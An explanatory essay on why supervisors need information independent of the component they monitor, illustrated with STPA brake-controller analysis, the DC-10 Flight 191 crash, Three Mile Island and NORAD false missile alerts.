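# Independent verification of a component's behaviour in safety-critical control systems

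## How a supervisor learns what a component is doing

Aircraft, power stations and chemical plants depend on parts whose misbehaviour can kill people. The *component* is the part being checked, which may be a valve, a computer or a whole organisation. The *supervisor* is the person, program or body that the designers assign to notice the component's faults and act on them. Supervisors get much of their information from the component itself, for example through a lamp on its own circuit or a screen that its own software draws. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stated the principle that people cannot monitor automation "if the information used in monitoring is not independent from the thing being monitored". She made an exception for a few kinds of failure, such as a machine that stops altogether.

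Supervision is hardest when the component is a computer. To judge whether a computer is controlling a process correctly, an operator has to know what it should be doing at that moment, and in complicated modes of operation that information may exist only inside the computer. The computer can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the operator has to take over.

### The control loop

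Leveson's principle rests on the feedback loop, an idea from control theory. A household thermostat has all the parts of such a loop. The thermostat is the *controller*, the air in the room is the *controlled process*, and the householder has chosen a setpoint of 20 degrees. A *sensor* measures the air temperature and returns it as *feedback*. The thermostat uses this feedback to update its *process model*, a controller's internal picture of the process it controls, which here holds little more than the current temperature and the setpoint. When the model shows that the room is colder than the setpoint, the thermostat sends a *command*, which a heater carries out. A human controller works in the same way, but an air traffic controller's process model holds far more variables, and much of it is in her head.

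One controller can also supervise another. If the householder is away and uses a phone app to adjust the thermostat and read the room temperature, the householder is the thermostat's supervisor. A diagram of these levels, with commands going down and feedback coming up, is called a *control structure*. Leveson extends it up through managers to regulators and governments. An oil refinery manager, for instance, makes decisions using a process model that includes the state of the safety equipment and the training of the staff.

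If the thermostat's sensor sticks at 20 degrees in January, the thermostat leaves the heater off, as it should at that reading, while the room cools to 14. The app still shows 20, as it does on a normal day.

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's account of why accidents happen, generalises from loops like this one. Designers and managers set constraints on a system's behaviour, for example that a spacecraft's descent engines must fire until it reaches the ground. An accident happens when the control structure fails to enforce a constraint. STAMP covers accidents caused by broken parts, and also those in which every part met its specification. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the Mars Polar Lander as an example in their handbook for STPA, a method of searching designs for such flaws. Sensors on the lander's legs signalled touchdown so that the software could cut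 the engines. Unfolding the legs was expected to produce false signals too, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

The same handbook describes another accident in which a controller acted sensibly on a wrong process model. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow. The switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, stayed locked. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into an embankment.

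The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* mark several points on the control loop where a process model can go wrong. A sensor can work badly or measure inaccurately, and feedback can arrive late or not at all. Leveson adds that designers can easily build, by accident, feedback that confirms the command instead of its effect. In a US Air Force system, an operator sent a command to open a relief valve, but the valve stayed shut. Two lamps on the control board lit up anyway, because their circuit detected signals reaching the valve, not the valve's position. The operator saw no reason to open the backup valve, and the system exploded.

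### Why a component's own report can hide its faults

Let R be everything a component reports during a mission, including its whole history. An alarm that uses only R sounds when R falls in some set S of possible reports. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that R falls in S when there is no fault, and its detection rate is the probability that R falls in S when there is one. If the fault leaves the distribution of R unchanged, these two rates are equal for any S, so the alarm's sounding is no evidence of a fault. Making the alarm more sensitive raises both rates equally. A longer record does not help either, because R already contains the whole record.

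Most faults change a component's report only a little, which limits how reliably any alarm can detect them. The *total variation distance* (TV) between the distributions of reports with and without a fault is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any one set of outcomes. An alarm's detection rate can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Since the miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate, the miss and false-alarm rates sum to at least 1 − TV. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting classifiers' mistakes, proves that the best possible test reaches this bound. With a TV of 0.3, an alarm that catches 40% of faults must also sound on at least 10% of fault-free missions. Both error rates can be zero only when the two distributions have essentially no outcomes in common, a result that the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives from the Neyman–Pearson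 lemma.

Fault-detection researchers define a detectable fault similarly. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) measures how far a fault shifts the results of a reliability test from their fault-free baseline. Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching*, call a fault detectable when the distribution of the system's trajectories with the fault is at least a chosen distance ε from the distribution without it. They compare whole trajectories because two distributions can overlap at any one instant and still diverge over time. However, their distance applies to the system's actual states, and a supervisor may see much less. For example, a cold room and a warm room are far apart by this measure, but the householder's app shows the same number for both.

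Comparing two measurements can reveal a fault that neither reveals alone. Suppose a valve is open at half of all inspections, at random, and a faulty indicator shows "open" half the time regardless of the valve's position. The indicator's record looks the same with or without the fault. Suppose also that a separate switch on the valve stem always reads correctly. Its record is also an even mixture of open and closed, but a working indicator always agrees with the switch, while a faulty one disagrees half the time. The chance that a faulty indicator gets through ten inspections without a disagreement is 1 in 1,024. If the fault corrupts both signals in the same way, however, they always agree and the comparison cannot detect it.

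A mathematical model can take the place of a duplicate instrument. The model predicts what a sensor should read, and a *monitor* tracks the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, called the residual. A monitor is a device or program that watches a component and raises an alarm or intervenes. Engineers call this approach *analytical redundancy*, and according to Ibrahim and colleagues, it underlies most classical methods. The prediction is only as independent as the data used to make it.

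Research on deliberate tampering reaches the same conclusion. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) calls an attack undetectable if the system could have produced the same output in normal operation, perhaps from a different starting state. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) gives the detector some knowledge of the true starting state, which can rule out the normal conditions that would otherwise explain the output. Because the attacker cannot alter this knowledge, a little of it can be more useful than a large amount of data that the attacker controls.

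### Silence and self-tests

Self-reports are still useful, because the argument covers only faults that leave the report unchanged, and many faults change it. The plainest case is a component that stops reporting altogether. A *watchdog timer* detects this by counting down and raising an alarm unless the component resets it in time. People are much worse at noticing that something has failed to happen. Leveson cites the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines flight at Amsterdam, in which the pilots did not notice the absence of a critical mode change.

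A nuclear power plant replaced the analogue unit that displayed alarms to its operators with a digital one. Staff argued that the swap was like-for-like and needed no safety analysis. When the new unit failed, its screens froze on the last picture instead of going blank as the old unit's had, and the operators did not immediately realise that they had no working alarm system.

Self-tests catch faults that leave the reporting part intact. Pressing the test button on a smoke detector or a panel lamp tests only some of the parts that a real alarm needs. For example, a button that only drives the horn cannot reveal that paint has sealed the vents. Leveson notes that alarms on a computer display are harder to test, and that testing them usually requires extra hardware or information that does not come through the computer. Test signals also have theoretical limits. For the systems analysed in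 the 2012 paper on attacks, injecting them did not improve detection by a monitor that already took account of how the system changes over time.

Supervisors may also fail to use independent information. People become less vigilant when their only task is to watch a reliable machine, and after enough false alarms they stop believing real ones.

### When one cause disables both the component and the check

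If a check fails independently of the component, the probability of an undetected fault is the probability of a fault multiplied by the probability that the check misses it. A shared cause of failure makes undetected faults more likely than this. Suppose, for illustration, that a component develops a fault once in 1,000 missions and that an independent check misses 1 fault in 100. An undetected fault then occurs once in 100,000 missions. If a tenth of the faults also disable the check, those faults always go undetected, and the check still misses 1 in 100 of the rest. The share of faults that escape is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%, which gives about 11 undetected faults in 100,000 missions.

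| Faults that also disable the check | Other faults that the check misses | Undetected faults per 100,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 10.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |

In the third row, making the check ten times better hardly reduces the undetected faults, because nearly all of them come from the shared cause. Reducing the overlap to 1 in 100 removes four fifths of them, but the overlap is the number engineers are least able to estimate. Before the Air Force explosion, an extensive quantitative analysis had assigned a low probability to both relief valves failing together. The analysis left out the possibility that a mistake in the wiring of a lamp could leave the second valve unused, and nobody had a way to estimate the probability of that mistake.

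In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables both a component and the check on it. Leveson and Thomas give an example from 2013, when two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Fans and valves were supposed to clear smoke from a failing battery, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move.

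Whether a check is independent depends on what it shares with the component. Two gauges on one sensor repeat a single measurement. If two sensors feed one computer, a fault in the computer can corrupt both signals. Separate computers with the same design can make the same mistake on the same input, and even programs written by different teams may share errors. Equipment that is otherwise separate may share a compartment or power supply. An inspector may work for the organisation under inspection, or know only what that organisation chooses to report.

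### The DC-10 at Chicago

On 25 May 1979, the left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing tore away from American Airlines Flight 191, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, during take-off from Chicago O'Hare. The aircraft crashed after 31 seconds in flight, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), the crew could have flown the aircraft without the engine. They had no indication of how its separation had damaged the wing.

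As the pylon came off, it cut the hydraulic lines to the left wing's outer slats, panels on the front edge that extend to give more lift at low speed. Only trapped hydraulic fluid had been holding the slats out, so the airflow pushed them in. That raised the speed at which the left wing would stall, or lose its lift, to 159 knots. The pilots followed their procedure for an engine failure and let the aircraft slow from 172 knots towards a target of 153, and it began to roll at 159.

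The pilots needed to know that the slats had retracted, but they could not see the wing from the cockpit. The aircraft had a warning light for slats out of position and a "stick shaker" that vibrated the control column when a stall was near. *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that the light, the only stick-shaker motor, the left stall-warning computer and the position sensor on the left outer slats all stopped working when the aircraft lost the engine and its generator. The right stall-warning computer received no data from the left wing's slats, so restoring power to the stick shaker alone would not have produced a warning at the right speed.

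The designers had arranged for generators on the other engines to supply an engine's electrical circuits if it stopped. But this engine ripped out its cables as it separated, and the resulting short circuits probably tripped a relay meant to keep electrical faults from spreading. The relay cut the left-hand circuits off from the remaining generators, so the warnings lost power, though they would have kept working if the engine had only stopped.

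In simulator tests of Flight 191, pilots kept control at speeds above 159 knots, and the stall warning was working on the successful flights. Some pilots also recovered after the roll had begun, but they knew what had happened on the real flight. All the pilots agreed that nobody could reasonably have expected the Flight 191 crew to recognise the stall without warnings. Leveson concludes that the crew might have saved the aircraft if the warnings had worked, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

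During certification, McDonnell Douglas calculated that a loss of engine thrust combined with slat retraction on take-off was extremely improbable. The calculation left out the loss of a pylon, a single event that causes both. The rules did not then require manufacturers to account for several malfunctions arising from one failure. The FAA afterwards required every DC-10 to have two computers, each receiving slat positions from both wings.

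The pylon had cracked because of a maintenance shortcut. American Airlines removed the engine and pylon as one unit with a forklift, although the manufacturer's instructions called for separate removal. Airlines could write such procedures without approval from the manufacturer or the FAA, so both had to rely on the airlines, rather than an independent check, to learn of any damage. Continental Airlines used a similar method and damaged two of its own DC-10s, in December 1978 and February 1979. Its mechanics heard the metal fracture both times. Continental attributed both cases to maintenance error and reported neither to McDonnell Douglas or the FAA.

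## An aircraft brake controller analysed with STPA

McDonnell Douglas treated engine failure and slat retraction on the DC-10 as separate events, and missed the single event that could cause both. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts instead start with the outcomes they want to avoid and work down to the commands and information that could lead to them.

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA with a running example, the wheel brakes of an airliner. A computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) operates the brakes, and the flight crew has to notice if it goes wrong. The BSCU is therefore the component, and the flight crew is its supervisor.

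The analysis has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the commands that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one. They number every item and link it to the items it came from, so a reader can trace a requirement for a single valve back to the deaths or damage it is meant to prevent.

### Losses and hazards

A *loss* is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a damaged aircraft or a failed mission. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. The two differ because designers control only part of what leads to a loss. Engineers at a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, for example, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

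One hazard for an aircraft on the ground is coming too close to other objects. The handbook breaks this hazard down by what must be controlled to prevent it: deceleration, acceleration and steering. An aircraft may slow down too little after landing or after the crew abandons a take-off. It may also slow down after V1, the point in the take-off run beyond which stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

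Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, for instance that the aircraft must decelerate at a certain rate within a certain number of seconds of landing. The example does not specify the rate or the time because analysts can begin STPA before anyone has designed the brakes. For the same reason, they do not list "brake failure" as a hazard. That would focus their attention on broken brakes, and they might overlook cases in which the brakes work but the aircraft still does not stop.

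### Working out what feedback each controller needs

The control structure has the crew at the top, the BSCU in the middle and the wheel brakes at the bottom. The crew can arm the BSCU, switch it off, or brake manually. The BSCU has an autobrake function, which applies the brakes without further action by the crew, and an anti-skid function, which pulses them when the wheels skid.

Analysts next assign responsibilities to each controller. For each responsibility, they identify what information the controller needs, and then what feedback could provide it. The table follows the handbook's reasoning for the BSCU and for one of the crew's responsibilities.

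| Responsibility | What the controller has to know | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| BSCU: brake when the crew asks | The crew is asking for braking | Brake pedal |
| BSCU: pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds, inertial reference unit |
| BSCU: brake automatically after a landing or an abandoned take-off | The aircraft has landed, or the crew has abandoned the take-off | Weight on the wheels, throttle lever angle |
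| Crew: monitor braking, and switch off the BSCU and brake manually if it malfunctions | The BSCU is malfunctioning | Indication of BSCU faults |

An inertial reference unit measures the aircraft's motion without using the wheels. This gives the BSCU a second source of information about a skid, which can help it recognise that the wheels have locked while the aircraft is still moving. Leveson and Thomas also suggest giving the crew feedback about BSCU faults, but at this stage they do not specify what would detect those faults. A designer could therefore meet the requirement with a warning light that the BSCU itself switches on.

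### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Whether a command is safe depends on its context. Braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during a normal take-off. STPA defines an *unsafe control action* as a command that leads to a hazard when given or withheld in a particular context. The handbook gives four types of unsafe control action and describes them as provably complete.

| Type | The autobrake's command to brake | The crew's command to switch off the BSCU |
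|---|---|---|
| Withheld when needed | The autobrake is armed but does not brake after landing | The crew leaves the BSCU on when braking is abnormal |
| Given when unsafe | It brakes during a normal take-off, or brakes too weakly or unevenly after landing | The crew switches it off when the brakes are working and the aircraft needs anti-skid |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | It starts braking too long after touchdown | The crew switches it off before automatic braking or anti-skid has finished |
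| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Does not apply, because switching off has no duration |

The context must describe the actual situation, not the controller's belief about it. For example, "The crew leaves the BSCU on when braking is abnormal" is a correct entry. The crew's belief that the BSCU is working would be a possible cause and belongs in the fourth step.

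Analysts list an unsafe control action even if the design already has a safeguard against it. Leveson and Thomas explain that STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work or may not be enough. For example, a failure of the autobrake can be hazardous even though the pilots can always brake manually, because they may not realise in time that they need to.

The aircraft may not stop if the crew leaves a faulty BSCU on, but switching off a healthy one removes the anti-skid function, perhaps on a wet runway. Switching the unit off at the slightest doubt is therefore unsafe, and the crew needs information that distinguishes a faulty BSCU from a healthy one.

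### Why a crew might leave a faulty controller on

In the last step, analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could fail to have its effect. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has broken down, because its decision rules are wrong, or because another controller has told it to. It may also have a wrong process model, and Leveson and Thomas list four causes of this:

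- The controller receives incorrect information.
- It receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it.
- The information arrives late or never arrives.
- The design does not provide the information at all.

In the analysts' own scenario for the crew's mistake, braking is abnormal and the crew receives a fault indication, but it leaves the BSCU on because the operating procedures contain no instruction to switch it off.

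The example can be extended to a fault indicator that does not light, starting from another of the handbook's scenarios. The aircraft is rolling after landing, with the anti-skid function working, when the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero. The BSCU registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake.

Suppose that the BSCU also runs the test that controls its fault light, and that this test compares the braking the BSCU commands with the braking required by its process model. In that model, the aircraft has stopped and needs no braking. The BSCU commands none, so the test finds no fault and the light stays off. The crew assumed before landing that the BSCU was working, and the unlit light gives them no reason to think otherwise. Although no part has broken, the aircraft rolls down the runway with too little braking while the crew leaves the BSCU on.

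The light and the braking command both depend on the same wheel-speed signal and the same misinterpretation of it. The light would stay dark even if its test were more sensitive, and so would a second light driven by the same test. If the light also drew its power from the BSCU, a power failure could disable both. Leveson and Thomas warn in general terms about controllers that assume a default value when they receive no feedback. A crew makes this kind of assumption when it takes a dark light to mean "no fault".

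Any delay before the crew takes over braking also matters. For example, an aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second (about 136 knots) and brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared stops in about 820 metres. If it first rolls for five seconds without slowing, it needs another 350 metres.

### Feedback that bypasses the BSCU

The scenario leads to a requirement that also extends the handbook's example. The crew must receive measurements of brake pressure and deceleration soon enough to take over, by a path that does not run through the BSCU or depend on its power supply. A pressure sensor at the brakes would show whether the brakes were on, regardless of the BSCU's estimate of the aircraft's speed. An inertial reference unit could supply the deceleration, provided its reading reached the cockpit separately.

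Measuring both brake pressure and deceleration is better than measuring only one, because either can be low without a fault. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft slows down too little with its brakes fully on because its tyres are sliding over water. Switching off the BSCU would then be a mistake. Deceleration can also look normal while the wheel brakes do nothing, because reverse thrust and spoilers (panels on the wing) help slow the aircraft after landing. If both pressure and deceleration are low, a fault in the braking system is much more likely, but not certain, because anti-skid is designed to lower the pressure when the wheels slip.

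The crew also has to know what the readings should be. Here the pilots chose the autobrake setting, so they know roughly how quickly the aircraft should slow.

Pilots on board can also feel the aircraft slowing, which gives them feedback that designers don't have to install. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the University of Graz, where the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, and pilots pressed the brakes harder and for longer, evidently because they had been relying on that movement. However, pilots can't tell from the feeling of slowing whether it comes from the wheel brakes or the reverse thrust, and a pilot flying from the ground does not feel it at all.

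The handbook's drawings of different control structures show the same choice more generally. In a strict chain, the top controller sends commands to a middle controller, which operates the process, and feedback returns the same way. This makes responsibilities clear, but the top controller reacts more slowly and depends more on the middle one. In another structure, the top controller can also command or observe the process directly. The handbook's example is a crew that normally brakes through automation but can bypass it in an emergency. A manual brake lets commands bypass the automation, and the pressure gauge would do the same for feedback. Without the gauge, a crew could use the manual brake to take over from the BSCU but might not know when to do so.

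A signal that bypasses the BSCU on the control structure diagram may not bypass it in the aircraft. The arrows show what information passes between controllers and processes, not the wires that carry it, and the diagram usually leaves out physical facts such as which parts sit close together. An analyst could draw a line from the brakes straight to the crew even if the signal passed through the BSCU's circuit board. On the DC-10, the slat warning light and the stick shaker were separate devices, but both lost power when the engine came off. Analysts add sensors and actuators to the diagram in the fourth step of STPA, which is the natural point to trace each signal through its wiring, computers and power supply.

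### How STPA compares with older methods

Engineers searched designs for hazards for decades before STPA. In *fault tree analysis*, they start with an unwanted event and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), they ask how each part could fail and what would happen next. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost.

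*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) contradicts the first part of that claim. It compares two analyses of a collision avoidance system for cars, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, who had experience with safety-critical systems, applied FMEA using the same documents, without reviewing the earlier results. The authors roughly estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

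| | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Found with FMEA | 21 |
| Found with STPA | 22 |
| Found with both | 13 |
| Distinct hazards in total | 30 |

By subtraction, FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed. The exact numbers depend on how finely an analyst divides hazards, and two STPA entries were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. Only one analyst applied each method, so the differences may come from the analysts as much as from the methods. Still, either method alone would have missed about a quarter of the combined list. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

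Comparisons with fault trees have favoured STPA more clearly. Sulaman and colleagues describe a study by Ishimatsu's team of an unmanned Japanese cargo spacecraft that supplies the International Space Station. Using STPA, the team found all the causes in the fault trees used to certify the spacecraft, and others in the software and the overall system design. Sulaman's team also describes how Fleming's team applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, and derived 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analyses. But Sulaman's team points out that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with older methods.

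ARP 4761, a standard guide to safety assessment in the aviation industry, contains a worked example of a wheel brake system, and an MIT report analysed the same system with STPA. The report, as quoted in the mailing-list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, concluded that STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. Matthew Squair objected that the report had only rerun one example from a guide. Ladkin (2014) replied that this was a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising too far from it. An example written to teach a procedure may well be less thorough than a manufacturer's real assessment.

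*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes the largest trial, in which about 20 FAA specialists, together with experts from NASA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the European and Brazilian regulators, applied STPA to real systems that had already been through the usual safety assessments. They then compared their results with problems that had emerged in service, which neither they nor the original teams had known about.

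The participants reported finding real flaws that the original teams had overlooked, and all of them thought that STPA added something to current practice. This is a more realistic test than rerunning a textbook example. However, the conclusions come from surveys of the participants, the trial did not include a full certification project, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The participants also noticed that a manufacturer that finds extra weaknesses by using a new method has little reason to share them with a regulator that does not require the method.

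Together, these studies give good reason to think that STPA finds hazards that other methods miss, particularly hazards that arise without a component failing, but they don't show that it can replace those methods.

### Objections to the method

The results of STPA depend heavily on who carries it out. Thomas and Van Houdt advise teams to include a facilitator, normally someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects, and warn that success is limited without suitable training and guidance. Giving several teams the same design and counting the scenarios they had in common would test this dependence more directly. The comparison by Sulaman and colleagues could not test it, because only one person used STPA.

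Another objection is that STPA gives no probabilities. Aviation engineers often work to numerical targets, and Leveson and Thomas quote two for brakes. An aircraft should lose all wheel braking during a landing or abandoned take-off fewer than 5 times in 10 million flights. Undetected braking of one wheel during take-off, without the wheel locking, should happen fewer than 5 times in a billion flights. They think such targets may have been reasonable when brakes were almost entirely hardware with known failure rates, but that nobody can show that a system full of software meets them. They add that people are bad at estimating how likely unusual events are, and that project teams have dismissed plausible scenarios as too unlikely to matter.

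In the FMEA of the collision avoidance system, the analyst scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three scores. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4, or 80. An attacker posing as one of the car's sensors also had the maximum severity, but scored only 5 × 1 × 3, or 15, because the analyst judged it very improbable. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can be misleading.

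The reply is convincing for the dark fault light, since there are no records to show how often a programmer will overlook a momentary zero. It is weaker for pumps, valves and sensors, which have failure records. Engineers with a limited budget also have to decide which scenarios to deal with first. STPA lets them rank scenarios by how serious the loss is, but not by how likely it is.

It is also hard to know when a set of loss scenarios written the older way is complete, because an analyst can always think of one more cause. With unsafe control actions, analysts know they have considered every way in which a command can be unsafe once they have checked it against the four types.

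John Thomas has developed a newer procedure to deal with this, described in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024). It divides scenarios into four broad classes before the analyst adds any detail. For an unsafe control action, the analyst first supposes that the feedback correctly showed the situation and asks why the controller still acted as it did, then supposes that the feedback was inadequate and asks why it was. The other two classes cover commands that were safe when the controller gave them but were not followed properly.

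Thomas reports that eight years of trials always turned up scenarios that people had overlooked. He also says that analysts are more consistent and have clear criteria for when to stop. But the procedure has more rules, takes longer to learn, and may or may not take longer to carry out. These are Thomas's own observations, and he developed the procedure. The extra scenarios suggest that the older procedure left gaps.

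Applying the procedure to the brakes makes it much harder to miss a fault light that stays dark when the BSCU is faulty. If the crew has left a faulty BSCU on, their feedback either correctly showed the fault or did not. The handbook's scenario about missing instructions belongs to the first case, and an analyst who stopped there would see that the second had no scenario. Writing one still requires knowledge of the particular design, because the analyst cannot learn from the four classes that the fault light and the braking command rely on the same wheel-speed signal.

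## Control-room indications at Three Mile Island and NORAD

A light similar to the dark fault light in the hypothetical brake example misled the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. For more than two hours they believed a valve had closed, while the reactor lost cooling water through it. In 1979 and 1980, computers falsely warned US military officers of Soviet missile attacks. The officers recognised each mistake within minutes because they could look at data that came straight from satellites and radars.

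### What the valve light measured

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opens and lets steam and water escape through a discharge pipe. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can close a backup, the block valve.

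At 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the pumps stopped, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6% of the earlier output. By 13 seconds the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close. The control system cut the electric power that had opened it, but the valve stuck open.

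The light on the control panel showed only whether an electromagnet had power. The electromagnet opens a small pilot valve, which releases the fluid pressure holding the main valve shut. When the power stopped, the light went out whether or not the main valve had closed, so the operators could not tell from the light whether the valve was stuck. The lamps in Leveson's example of the Air Force relief valve had the same flaw.

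Staff had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, so they already knew about the fault that the light failed to reveal. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that the operators relied on the light and did not heed other signs that the valve was open.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of water, over a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain line that the operators were using.

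### Evidence that the operators explained away

Emergency pumps could have replaced the lost water. They started automatically two minutes into the accident, injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since the pressure then becomes hard to control.

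The level gauge correctly measured the water in the pressurizer, but no instrument showed how much water was left around the reactor core. Water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer.

A thermometer on the discharge pipe came closest to a direct check on the valve, because escaping steam and water heat the pipe. One emergency procedure stated that a temperature of 200°F (93°C) indicated an open relief valve. Another called for closing the block valve at 130°F (54°C). But the relief valve or a neighbouring one had been leaking slightly, so the pipe was usually hot. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the Commission that he had seen readings of about 198°F, and sometimes just over 200°F, in the logs. He remembered readings of around 230°F on the morning of the accident and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded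 temperature reached 285°F (141°C).

The thermometer did not depend on the signal that drove the light, but the leak had made it much less useful. Normal readings were already above the lower limit and occasionally above the higher one, so exceeding either limit no longer distinguished a stuck valve from normal operation. But 285°F was still well outside the range Zewe described. His explanation was also easy to test, because a pipe heated only by a brief opening of the valve should have cooled as the morning went on.

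Other signs of the leak appeared over the next hour or so.

| Time | What the operators observed | Cause | Their response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:11 | An alarm for high water in the sump, the pit that collects leaks in the reactor building | Water from the relief valve had overflowed its drain tank | They did not know where the water came from, and later stopped the sump pumps |
| 4:20 | A higher neutron count in the core | Steam bubbles were displacing water | They did not recognise its meaning |
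| After 5:00 | The main cooling pumps shook violently | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | They feared damage to the pumps and pipes, and shut the pumps down |

George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45. Neither he nor the crew had ever seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure, in the plant or in simulator training. Most of their information was correct, but they interpreted it using a process model (STPA's term) in which the relief valve was closed. The procedure for a stuck relief valve was little help because it did not state that the reactor would keep losing water until someone closed the block valve.

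The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, but witnesses disagreed about why. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, remembered asking about the valve in a telephone call shortly after 6:00. Edward Frederick, a control room operator, credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to do. In the first two accounts, the suggestion came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours in the control room.

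The pressure began to rise once the operators shut the block valve. They could have closed it much earlier to test whether the relief valve was leaking. For reasons that remain unexplained, they did not restart full emergency injection for almost another hour. By 6:48 as much as two thirds of the core may have been above the water. The President's Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods, although only a small part of the radioactive iodine escaped from the plant.

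### Operator error and earlier warnings

Other investigations concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that leaving the emergency pumps on would have prevented serious damage, but it thought operator error was too shallow an explanation. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to learn from earlier incidents.

A September 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, supports the Commission's view. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with emergency injection. The consequences were not serious because they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Since crews at two different plants made the same mistake, the cause is more likely to lie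 in their shared training and equipment than in the individuals.

Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned his company that such an event at full power could damage the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, pointed out the danger in January 1978. An engineer at another electricity company had analysed the same combination of rising level and falling pressure. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC passed this information on to the companies running the plants. The operators therefore lacked a source of information independent of their control-room instruments.

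Regulators and manufacturers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which automatic equipment must handle because people would react too slowly. Operators most need good information during small leaks, which develop slowly and leave more for them to do. Because of the focus on large breaks, engineers had studied these smaller accidents least closely.

### False missile warnings

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) was a joint command of the United States and Canada. At its command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, computers analysed data from warning sensors around the world and sent the results to other command posts. These included the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which had nuclear bombers on alert, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. In this case the component is NORAD's system of computers and communications equipment, and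 the duty officers at the command posts are its supervisors.

The warning system used satellites to detect the infrared radiation from a missile's burning motor and ground radars to track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of two senators who investigated the incidents of June 1980, describes this combination as a fundamental feature of the design. Using both kinds of sensor mattered because either could be wrong. In October 1979, for example, a radar wrongly identified a spent rocket falling out of orbit as a missile launch.

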